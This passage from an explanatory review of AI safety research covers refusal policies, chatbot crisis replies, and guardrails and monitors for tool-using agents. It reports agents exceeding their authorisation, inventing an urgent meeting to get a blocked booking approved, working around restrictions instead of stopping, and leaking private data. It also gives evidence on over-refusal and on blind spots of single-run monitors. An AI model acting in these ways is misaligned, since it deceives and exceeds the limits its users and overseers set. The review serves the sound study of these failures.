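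The data filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At the strictest threshold, the filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The filter hurt predictions for some groups more than others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about female actors. Text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best, suffered the largest loss of any ethnic group. Tweets in African-American English also lost more than tweets in the English that white Americans typically use.

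Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with four detoxification methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They compared harmless tweets in African-American English with tweets of the same content in white-aligned English. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. With another method at its strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high in African-American English as in white-aligned English, compared with about three times as high without detoxification.

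Crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 prompts. When the prompts were in African-American English, the detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style, and they often changed the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled examples that these methods learn from. Labellers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Abusive comments also frequently target minorities, so the words for those groups often appear in text that really is toxic. The classifiers learn both patterns and steer the model away from the dialect and from mentions of the groups.

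Both teams compared the same kind of model with and without filtering, so the filtering almost certainly caused the loss. However, they measured a decline in the quality of the text, not injury to anyone. Xu and colleagues argue that the harm is real because speakers of African-American English may have to change how they write to get good service. On the other hand, Welbl and colleagues' raters found text from the filtered models about as readable as text from unfiltered ones. The strictest data filter also reduced toxicity after prompts in both dialects, if anything by more in African-American English.

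Neither team tested a chatbot, so their figures don't apply directly to current products. But in their 2026 review, Ramnauth and colleagues still list subtle harm, implicit bias and languages other than English as gaps in what content classifiers cover. They also say the classifiers can cause overly cautious refusals.

### From judging the request to judging the reply

Chatbot developers later trained models to refuse harmful requests. A model trained this way decided whether a request was harmful, then either answered in full or refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI moved away from this method.

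Refusal rules work well when a request is openly malicious, but badly for "dual-use" requests, which have both legitimate and dangerous purposes. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked about igniting fireworks from a distance. It refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. A stricter rule would have blocked both requests, even from a professional who runs firework displays. Researchers call such needless refusals over-refusal.

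OpenAI's replacement, safe completion, judges the reply instead. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or refuse with a reason and some safer alternatives. During training, each reply to a safety-related request earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a good alternative. In this invented example, a user asks the fireworks question.

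| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that points to safety standards and training | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A bare refusal now scores very low, so the scoring favors replies that offer something useful. But because the scores are multiplied, a reply with a minor violation can score higher than a perfectly safe one, as in the last row.

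Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

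Among safe replies to malicious prompts, the safe-completion model's scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the refusal-trained model's, on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition. Human reviewers are a better test because they judged replies to 2,000 prompts without OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

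GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On prompts related to biological weapons, 15% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

Other researchers have tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity so that the model still declines the same requests but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

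Using safe completion, GPT-5 answered the fireworks question by withholding the figures and suggesting published standards, the manufacturer's data and certified equipment. That is sensible advice for a stranger, but it gives a licensed professional who needs the figures less help than o3 did. The method's safety assessment is also based only on the reply, so it can't help much when the danger comes from the user's situation rather than the information.

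### Replies to people in distress

Giving a helpline number is about as safe as a chatbot's reply can be, but it may not help a person who is thinking about suicide at all. The chatbot can also refuse to discuss the subject, or continue the conversation and try to help.

Refusing is clearly right when an answer would help someone die. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the evidence, describes a study in which McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions, repeating each question 100 times. All three declined to answer the questions that experts had rated as very high risk, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Across the studies in the review, chatbots did worst on intermediate-risk cases.

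Too much caution can also make chatbots less helpful. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, cites a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention advice, and suggests that developers may have overcorrected. It also cites research in which chatbots showed crisis resources in some low-risk situations but missed more obvious high-risk ones.

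A fixed referral to crisis services has become the standard chatbot response to users who express suicidal thoughts, and California has required companion chatbots to refer these users since January 2026. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. In each conversation, the scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each recommendation to seek outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

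Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, so a test that covered only this reply would pass nearly all of them. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user declined it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first rejection, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five cases where the researchers tested two consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

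A chatbot that keeps referring a user to help may still fail to ask whether they are safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked this in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject had changed. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is the opposite of what suicide-prevention training teaches volunteers to do. Chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of those.

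Nepal and colleagues used a scripted user and tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add. They measured what the chatbots wrote, not whether anyone got help. Two surveys come closer to measuring that.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One person became frustrated with the suggestions and went to sleep. But 60% took some other positive step: 22% tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative.

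These figures are encouraging, but 79% of the group were satisfied with their chatbot conversation, and only four people said they had been actively suicidal when they turned to it. People who had a very bad experience may have been less likely to respond, and anyone who died could not have responded. The study also had no comparison group. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that helplines reduce immediate risk, so the results don't mean that helplines fail the people who call them.

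*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About 89% had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis help, and nearly all of these people thought a chatbot should make that suggestion. Yet receiving it had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). The interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit or a moderate harm.

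A suggestion to talk to a friend, relative or peer was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (95% interval 1.34 to 3.49). It was also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than the suggestion to contact a professional was. One possible reason is that 62% of participants had used AI because they didn't want to burden or worry other people. A helpline number doesn't address that worry, but a chatbot might by helping someone choose a friend and write a short message. The survey can't establish this, because people who already had supportive friends may have been more likely both to get the suggestion and to follow it.

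Fuller answers also have risks. Helping users organise their thoughts was the chatbot behaviour most closely linked to delaying action on suicidal or self-harm urges. But 54% of participants said a chatbot had at some point treated a harmful behaviour as normal, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among the 21 participants who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, the figure was 90%. A chatbot behaving like a therapist and encouraging the user to keep talking were both associated with greater reliance on AI.

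The survey also asked how a chatbot should reply to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. The most popular option was to acknowledge the person's statement and then show crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, with 22% ranking it first and 25% last. Those with no recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred crisis resources or a transfer to a human over more conversation with the chatbot, while those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference. A rule that transfers everyone to a human would therefore be least welcome among the people it is mainly for, although that doesn't make the rule wrong.

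None of these studies randomly assigned people to a refusal, a referral or a fuller answer, so the best reply is still uncertain. Good evidence shows that chatbots now give referrals reliably, but there is little evidence that the referrals lead people to professional help. The evidence that a referral makes anyone worse off is much weaker and consists mainly of accounts of frustration and feeling dismissed. A reasonable approach would be to keep the referral, ask what makes it hard to use, and help the person reach someone they trust.

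### A safety instruction in 16 languages

Most of this research was in English. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026) argues that an instruction that makes a system safer in English can make it more harmful in another language. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations in which ten copies of a language model played people living in a closed facility. Over 15 turns, an authority figure introduced sexual pressure, punished people who resisted and finally enforced silence.

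Fukui instructed some of the ten agents to protect vulnerable people and refuse to take part in harm, then counted keywords and markers in the transcripts to calculate a "collective pathology" index. Sexual content and private thoughts (text in brackets or asterisks) raised the index, and protective language lowered it. The first study used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, with 15 runs for each combination of language and number of instructed agents.

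| Agents with the safety instruction | Average index in English | Average index in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 2 of 10 | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 5 of 10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 8 of 10 | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| All 10 | −1.22 | +1.00 |

As the number of instructed agents increased from zero to ten, the index fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English and rose by 0.77 in Japanese. Fukui's explanation is that about 89% of the protective language in Japanese appealed to group harmony, such as by urging everyone to support each other. In English the share was 41%, and agents more often defended a particular person or tried to change the procedure. But the Japanese share was the same without the instruction, so it can't explain the rise by itself.

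A second study covered 16 languages in 1,174 runs. The instruction lowered the index in eight of them, including English, Russian and Turkish, but not in the other eight, which included Japanese, Dutch, Italian and French. Taken together, those other eight showed no statistically significant rise.

There are several reasons to doubt that the instruction did harm in Japanese. The difference between the two groups of languages came entirely from the markers of private thought, while the instruction's effect on sexual content and protective language didn't differ significantly between the groups. An agent that writes more of its thoughts in brackets isn't obviously more dangerous. And when the authority figure enforced silence, the instruction raised the share of Japanese-speaking agents who refused from 52% to 74%. These still count as refusals, although Fukui objects that they were collective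 and did not confront anyone in particular.

The rise in Japanese also did not appear in two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. That test is weak, though, because the instruction was meant to increase protective language and didn't reliably do so in either model. The first study was exploratory, and the instruction was always in English, even when the agents spoke another language. Many companies do the same, but a Japanese instruction might have worked better.

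The English result is fairly strong, at least for Llama. The Japanese result is a good reason to test safety instructions in every language a product supports, but it is weak evidence that they cause harm. All of the evidence comes from models role-playing with each other, with no human users.

### Whether refusals send people elsewhere

A common argument against refusals is that users go to a less careful chatbot, a forum or a search engine instead. If so, a company's safety figures would improve while the harm happened on another service. There seems to be no direct measurement of this, and none of the studies above followed users from a refusal to the next place they looked.

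Even if many people switch to another source after a refusal, the refusal doesn't necessarily induce the harm that follows. If one chatbot refuses to give someone instructions for hurting a neighbour and another provides them, the first chatbot's refusal failed to prevent the harm but didn't cause it. Now suppose a chatbot refuses to say whether two medicines are safe together, and the person who asked is harmed by following bad advice on a forum. If the chatbot would have answered correctly, the refusal induced that harm.

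Differences between chatbots make switching easy. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, a user who disliked repeated referrals could have found several chatbots that dropped the subject at once. This does not show that users actually switch for that reason.

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16% of participants said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. About a fifth of all participants had turned to AI because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. If a chatbot refused to talk to these people, few of them would probably go straight to a clinic. They might try another chatbot or tell nobody. But the survey can't establish whether AI had replaced other support or filled a gap.

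The accounts that Ajmani and colleagues collected come closest to a record of what people do next, and they are more hopeful, since most people took a positive step after the conversation. However, users had found most of those conversations helpful, so the accounts provide little evidence of what people do after a refusal.

A company could test the claim for ordinary requests, such as questions about medicines. It could randomly give some users a bare refusal and others a safe completion, then ask both groups a day later where else they had looked and what they had found. The company's logs wouldn't be enough, because they don't show what users do on other services.

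## Approving a software agent's actions one at a time

An agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools such as a calendar, an email account or a payment service, so it can do more than write replies as a chatbot does. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the details, such as "read calendar, Monday to Friday". Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call. Arranging one meeting may take several calls.

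A guardrail between the model and its tools can approve or block each call. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares three common arrangements. The user can approve every action, another model can review each one, or the user can set standing rules, such as "ask me before spending money".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail of this kind for Claude Code, a programming agent. Calls that only read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the user's project. A second model reviews the rest, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a bad action. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, point out that a guardrail can check only the actions that pass through it, so an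 agent that runs its own code may open an unchecked network connection.

Agents often exceed their authority by accident. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), they did so in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents tasks with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut, and the most capable models overstepped at rates of 43 to 61%. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without it on 86% of the tasks.

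Many of these failures can be seen in a single action. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on chores such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies when personal items were also visible. Twelve leaked private information in more than half of the scenarios, though the researchers had deliberately searched for scenarios that cause leaks. A guardrail could catch such a leak by comparing the message with the task.

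Reviewing actions one at a time won't catch every action that goes too far. The reviewing model in Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real examples, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had already consented to it. A better reviewer could reduce such errors, but it would still miss failures that don't appear in any single action.

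### Permitted disclosures that add up

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free, but not why a slot is busy. The assistant reads the calendar, picks slots and sends them, and a guardrail approves each step.

Suppose the user has agreed to share at most six free slots with an outside company. The assistant proposes three, the company turns them down, and the assistant proposes three more, then another three. Each message is within the limit, but together they share nine slots. A guardrail that judges each message separately approves all three, while one that keeps a running total blocks the third. Small risks can add up in a similar way even when a shield is in place.

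Pandey and colleagues tested three set-ups on a calendar task in which disclosures could together exceed what the user had consented to. The agents were two freely available models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and Google's Gemma-4. The table shows how many runs out of 60 exceeded the user's consent.

| Guardrail | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 0 |
| Check of each action's intent | 20 | 0 |
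| Running total of disclosures | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance, so checking the intent of each action had no measurable effect. The running total prevented every failure. It also blocked nothing in two sets of 60 harmless runs, which suggests that its false-alarm rate on such tasks is below about 5%. Gemma-4 never exceeded the user's consent, so the amount of harm the gap causes depends on the agent.

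A guardrail sometimes has to track where information came from. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. It copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the guardrail can catch the violation only if it has recorded what went into the file.

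The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built keeps such a record. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 of 80 when they removed the record. When the monitor blocked suspicious actions, agents completed slightly fewer legitimate runs. One completed 100 of 120 instead of 104, and another completed 106 instead of 110. Hidden instructions in documents caused the violations in these tests, but an honest mistake could produce the same sequence of actions.

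### A fault that appears only when two runs are compared

The assistant can also let a private reason influence which slots it offers. Suppose the user is busy at 9:00 and free at 10:00 and 11:00.

| | Reason the user is busy at 9:00 | Slot offered |
|---|---|---|
| **Run A** | Ordinary meeting | 10:00 |
| **Run B** | Confidential interview | 11:00 |

The assistant's offer depends on why the user is busy, although the user agreed to share only when they are busy. The assistant may just be leaving the user a break after the interview. Neither message mentions the interview, and both offer a time when the user is free.

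How much this reveals depends on the assistant's habits and whether the recipient knows them. Suppose one in ten of the user's 9:00 appointments is an interview. If the assistant offers 11:00 after every interview and never otherwise, a recipient who knows this can be certain that the 9:00 appointment is an interview. If it also offers 11:00 after half of the ordinary meetings, the offer raises the recipient's estimate of the chance of an interview only from 10% to 18%.

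Pandey and colleagues express the user's restriction as a rule about pairs of runs. Let c be everything in the calendar and D(c) the part that may affect what the assistant discloses, here the free and busy times. Let m be the assistant's message and α(m) the part of it that matters for privacy, such as the slots offered and any reasons given. For any two runs of the same task,

if D(c₁) = D(c₂), then α(m₁) = α(m₂)

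Runs A and B break this rule because the free and busy times are the same but the slots offered are different.

No monitor can reliably detect violations of this rule from a single run. The rule compares pairs of runs, and a single run can only be paired with itself, which it always matches, so every run is compliant on its own. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can't flag a compliant run, so it can't flag any run and detects no violations. This remains true even if the monitor is more intelligent or has more information about the run.

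The theorem relies on a strict definition of a false alarm. If the agent's notes included "offer 11:00 because of the interview", a monitor could sensibly flag the run. The definition still counts this as a false alarm, because the run is compliant on its own and the assistant might have offered 11:00 anyway. The theorem therefore rules out a detector with no false alarms, but it does not rule out a useful detector that raises some.

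### How much one run can reveal

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well a monitor could do from a single run. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violating runs it blocks and the share of clean runs it approves. A coin toss scores 50%. The best possible score is

½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if clean and violating runs look exactly alike and 1 if they never do.

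Suppose the monitor can read the calendar and finds an interview at 9:00. A leaking assistant always offers 11:00 after an interview, while a well-behaved one chooses between 10:00 and 11:00 at random. TV is then 0.5, and the best score is 75%. The monitor can reach that score by blocking every 11:00 offer that follows an interview, which catches all the leaks but also blocks half the harmless offers.

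Xu also found that language models make poor use of the evidence a single run contains. Nine models had to judge whether a reply contained another customer's data. When the leak was obvious, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that told the models to check whether the value suited the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% among the seven models tested this way. The sentence made no difference when clean and leaking replies looked identical.

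### Ways out and what they cost

Pandey and colleagues list three ways to detect violations of the pair rule: accepting false alarms, auditing the assistant offline, and comparing runs while it is in use. They also describe a way to prevent violations.

A guardrail that blocked every message after the assistant had read the reasons would catch every violation, but it would also block the harmless messages and make the assistant nearly useless. A looser rule would let more messages through, but it would miss some violations, and someone would have to review the false alarms.

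In an offline audit, a company would run the assistant on many invented calendars with the same free and busy times but different reasons for the busy times, and check whether the offers differed. An audit can't stop a message in a real conversation, and the company would have to repeat the audit for every new model. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so one pair of different offers proves little, and the auditor has to compare how often the assistant makes each offer. Xu shows that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about four times as many runs as detecting a 10-point one.

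Comparing runs during use requires at least one extra run of the task with different private information. In Xu's tests, models scored 50.4% with only an imagined second run, no better than chance. They scored 65.8% with a real second run, and 90.0% when they also had an explicit rule for comparing the two runs.

The comparison also has to ignore harmless changes in wording. When the models compared only the detail the customer had asked for, they missed 98.6% of the leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they counted any difference as a leak, they caught 90.4% of those leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

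The assistant can prevent the violation altogether by writing its offer from a version of the calendar that contains only free and busy times. This adapts an older security technique called secure multi-execution, which runs a separate copy of a program for each level of secrecy. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes a version that also compares the copies' public outputs to detect leaks. Prevention may require an extra run, and the assistant can no longer use the reasons for busy times helpfully, such as by leaving a break after an interview.

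For scheduling, prevention looks like the best choice because the calendar tool could leave the reasons out. Prevention would be harder for an assistant that answers private letters, because it has to read them first.

### Tests with language models as judges

Pandey and colleagues tested whether language models would notice the problem. They created pairs of runs like A and B in ten scenarios, and nine models judged each scenario three times. The models first judged the actions one at a time, then both runs together.

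Eight of the nine models never blocked an action when they judged step by step. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 of 30 trials, but it also did so in 1 of 30 trials in which the agent leaked nothing, so its blocks probably reflected general caution. All nine always blocked an obvious violation, in which the agent forwarded information to an outsider. When they received both runs together, eight flagged the violation every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

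The step-by-step approvals weren't errors of judgment, since nothing in either run was wrong on its own. The test illustrates the theorem and shows that most of these models can spot the difference when given both runs. The perfect scores may not carry over to ordinary use, where Xu found that harmless differences between replies make the comparison much harder.

The researchers constructed these violations, so the test doesn't show how often assistants commit them. Pandey and colleagues looked for one in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by giving it calendars that differed only in the private reason. They found no leak in 80 runs, which suggests a true rate below about 3.7% on that task. Their first analysis had reported a leak because a program that counted a word picked up a chance difference in phrasing. The assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions.

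They also surveyed the published designs of six guardrails, without running them, and found none that compares runs. All the experiments used small synthetic tasks, and the test of cumulative consent used only two models. The theorem doesn't depend on the survey or the experiments, but nobody has yet measured how often private reasons affect what an assistant discloses in real work with many tools.

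### Uncovered risk and false confidence

Both failures are uncovered risk rather than induced risk, because an assistant with no guardrail would have sent the same nine slots, or the same offer of 11:00. In the consent test, checking each action's intent barely changed the number of failures, and nothing suggests that the check caused any of them.

Approval could still cause harm by giving people false confidence. A user might give an agent access to an entire calendar only because a guardrail approves each step, or might stop reading the agent's messages. This would cause net harm only if people missed bad actions, felt protected anyway, and took more risks as a result.

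There is good evidence that people miss bad actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own work.

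Better approval requests lead people to approve fewer unacceptable actions. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge a mix of acceptable and unacceptable requests. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unacceptable ones with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% with a summary of the action's effects. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people.

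People also tend to feel more in control than they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing faults that caused no visible error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a clearer display of an agent's work with 12 people. The display helped them find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

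Yan's experiment comes closest to showing that feeling in control changes what people allow. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower among those who first set standing rules, yet people reported feeling highly in control under every arrangement.

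Most of the standing rules required the agent to ask first. When it did, the people who had set rules approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% among those who had set no rules and reviewed every action individually. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. But the two percentages don't cover quite the same actions, because some people had ruled certain actions out altogether. Even the group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, all of which would have gone ahead without a guardrail.

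None of these studies measured whether people give an agent more access or riskier work because it asks for approval. This matters most when approval stops few dangerous actions. If it stops 13.6% of them, as in Anthropic's test of human reviewers, the benefit would disappear if the agent attempted 16% more dangerous actions. If approval stops 89%, the agent would have to attempt about nine times as many to cancel the benefit.

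## What agents do after an action is blocked

A guardrail that blocks a dangerous action usually leaves the agent running, with its task unfinished. The benefit of the block depends on what the agent does next.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a hotel and a business-class flight, but company rules allow only economy on short flights unless there is an urgent business need. A guardrail blocks the flight booking. The agent could book economy instead, ask the employee whether the trip is urgent, or report that it can't make the booking. It could also keep resending the same request, or abandon the whole trip, including the hotel. Or it could make up an urgent client meeting to get the booking through.

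Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a similar flight request in *MENTOR*. Without a guardrail, the booking tool rejected business class with a message that it required an urgent need, and agents often invented one. An optimiser can be expected to turn to its next-best plan when the first is blocked. Here that plan is worse than the original, because the company still pays for business class and its records now contain a false statement prompted by the rejection. A guardrail called AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight.

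### Repeating the request or working around the block

Anand and colleagues found that stalling was the most common failure with other guardrails. In one airline task, a guardrail that used a language model as its judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches for flights. Its stated reason was that the agent needed the customer's confirmation, which the rules required only for certain actions. The agent repeated the same three look-ups until it ran out of steps.

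Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how often agents repeated blocked actions in simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. They tested five Qwen models with a guardrail that checks each tool call against formal rules. When the guardrail's message stated only that a call had not gone through, the agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions. They later met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 34 cases. That figure would be low even with ideal agents, because the rules prohibited some of the actions altogether.

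Stopping is often the right response, but only if the agent says that it has stopped. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. An agent passes if it reports that a necessary tool has failed, and fails if it works around the problem and presents the result as complete. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had found cases of its models taking unintended actions on real websites, and that in most of them the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

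### Telling the agent what it may do instead

A guardrail can make a useful next step more likely by explaining why it blocked an action. When Sankar and colleagues told agents which rule they had broken and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 and recoveries rose from 34 to 48. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guardrail, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with feedback. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% is not significant. Unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, and guarded agents carried out none.

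Sankar and colleagues also had a program search for a permitted version of each blocked call. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, typically in 2 milliseconds. But the search ran after the tests had finished, so it is unknown whether the agents would have used the permitted versions.

The guardrail that Anand and colleagues built suggests a specific permitted call, such as the same flight in economy. It also reminds the agent of unfinished duties and, up to a limit, prevents it from ending the task before they are done. They measured reliability as the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded in all five attempts. Across four sets of tasks, the guardrail raised this share by 3 to 27 percentage points for two commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, though the smallest gains could be due to chance.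 Running it cost at most about a cent per task and added a negligible delay, but the company's manual first has to be translated into formal rules. The system isn't designed for tasks in which the agent talks to people, so it can't help an agent that ought to ask the user.

Feedback is especially useful when only part of a task is dangerous. For example, an attacker may hide an instruction in a document that the agent reads for a harmless purpose. The guardrail in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can let the agent proceed, make it refuse, or explain why it should revise its plan. Sun and colleagues trained a language model to choose among these responses and compared it with the same model before training. The table shows averages for four agents and two kinds of attack.

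| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% |
| Model before training | 5% | 26% |
| Model after training | 10% | 69% |

The untrained model stopped more attacks, largely by making agents refuse everything. The trained model let through about twice as many attacks but preserved far more of the harmless work. That tradeoff is good if an attack can only waste time, but perhaps not if it can empty a bank account. The method also slows agents down because a second model checks every step and some steps need several attempts.

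### Looking further ahead

Some guardrails predict an action's later consequences before allowing it. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets one project running by changing the computer's main copy of Python. The change may break other programs that depend on the old version.

One guardrail uses a language model to predict both the immediate result of an action and its effect on the rest of the task. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its next step and its overall plan. In one test of an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the share of tasks that complied with safety policies rose from 87% to 99%, and task success rose from 22% to 35%. In a test involving hidden malicious instructions, compliance rose from 55% to 98% and success from 63% to 98%. The agent used 86% more tokens (the units of text that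 a model processes) and took about three times as long.

These gains are large, but little evidence suggests that they come from predicting distant harm. On the 44 tasks that Chen and colleagues selected for long-term risk, compliance was already 93% without a guardrail, so the rise to 100% came from three tasks. Compliance on those 44 tasks also reached 100% with a general safety instruction, but the agent then completed only one of them.

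*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with newer models in three settings. In the first, the agent received no predictions. In the second, it could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the third, a guardrail checked proposed actions and sent risky ones back for revision. The same model normally served as both agent and predictor.

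The experiments used two simulated environments, one with office-style tasks, such as filing reports and making reservations, and one with household tasks for a robot. The office tasks limit which tools, files and information the agent may use. Each cell in the table gives the results with no prediction, optional prediction and blocking, in that order.

| Model | Office safety score (0–100) | Office completion score (0–100) | Household tasks confirmed safe and successful | Household actions that failed |
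|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% | 21.8% / 17.4% / 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% | 9.9% / 10.2% / 11.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% | 8.4% / 6.3% / 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% | 6.1% / 7.2% / 12.7% |

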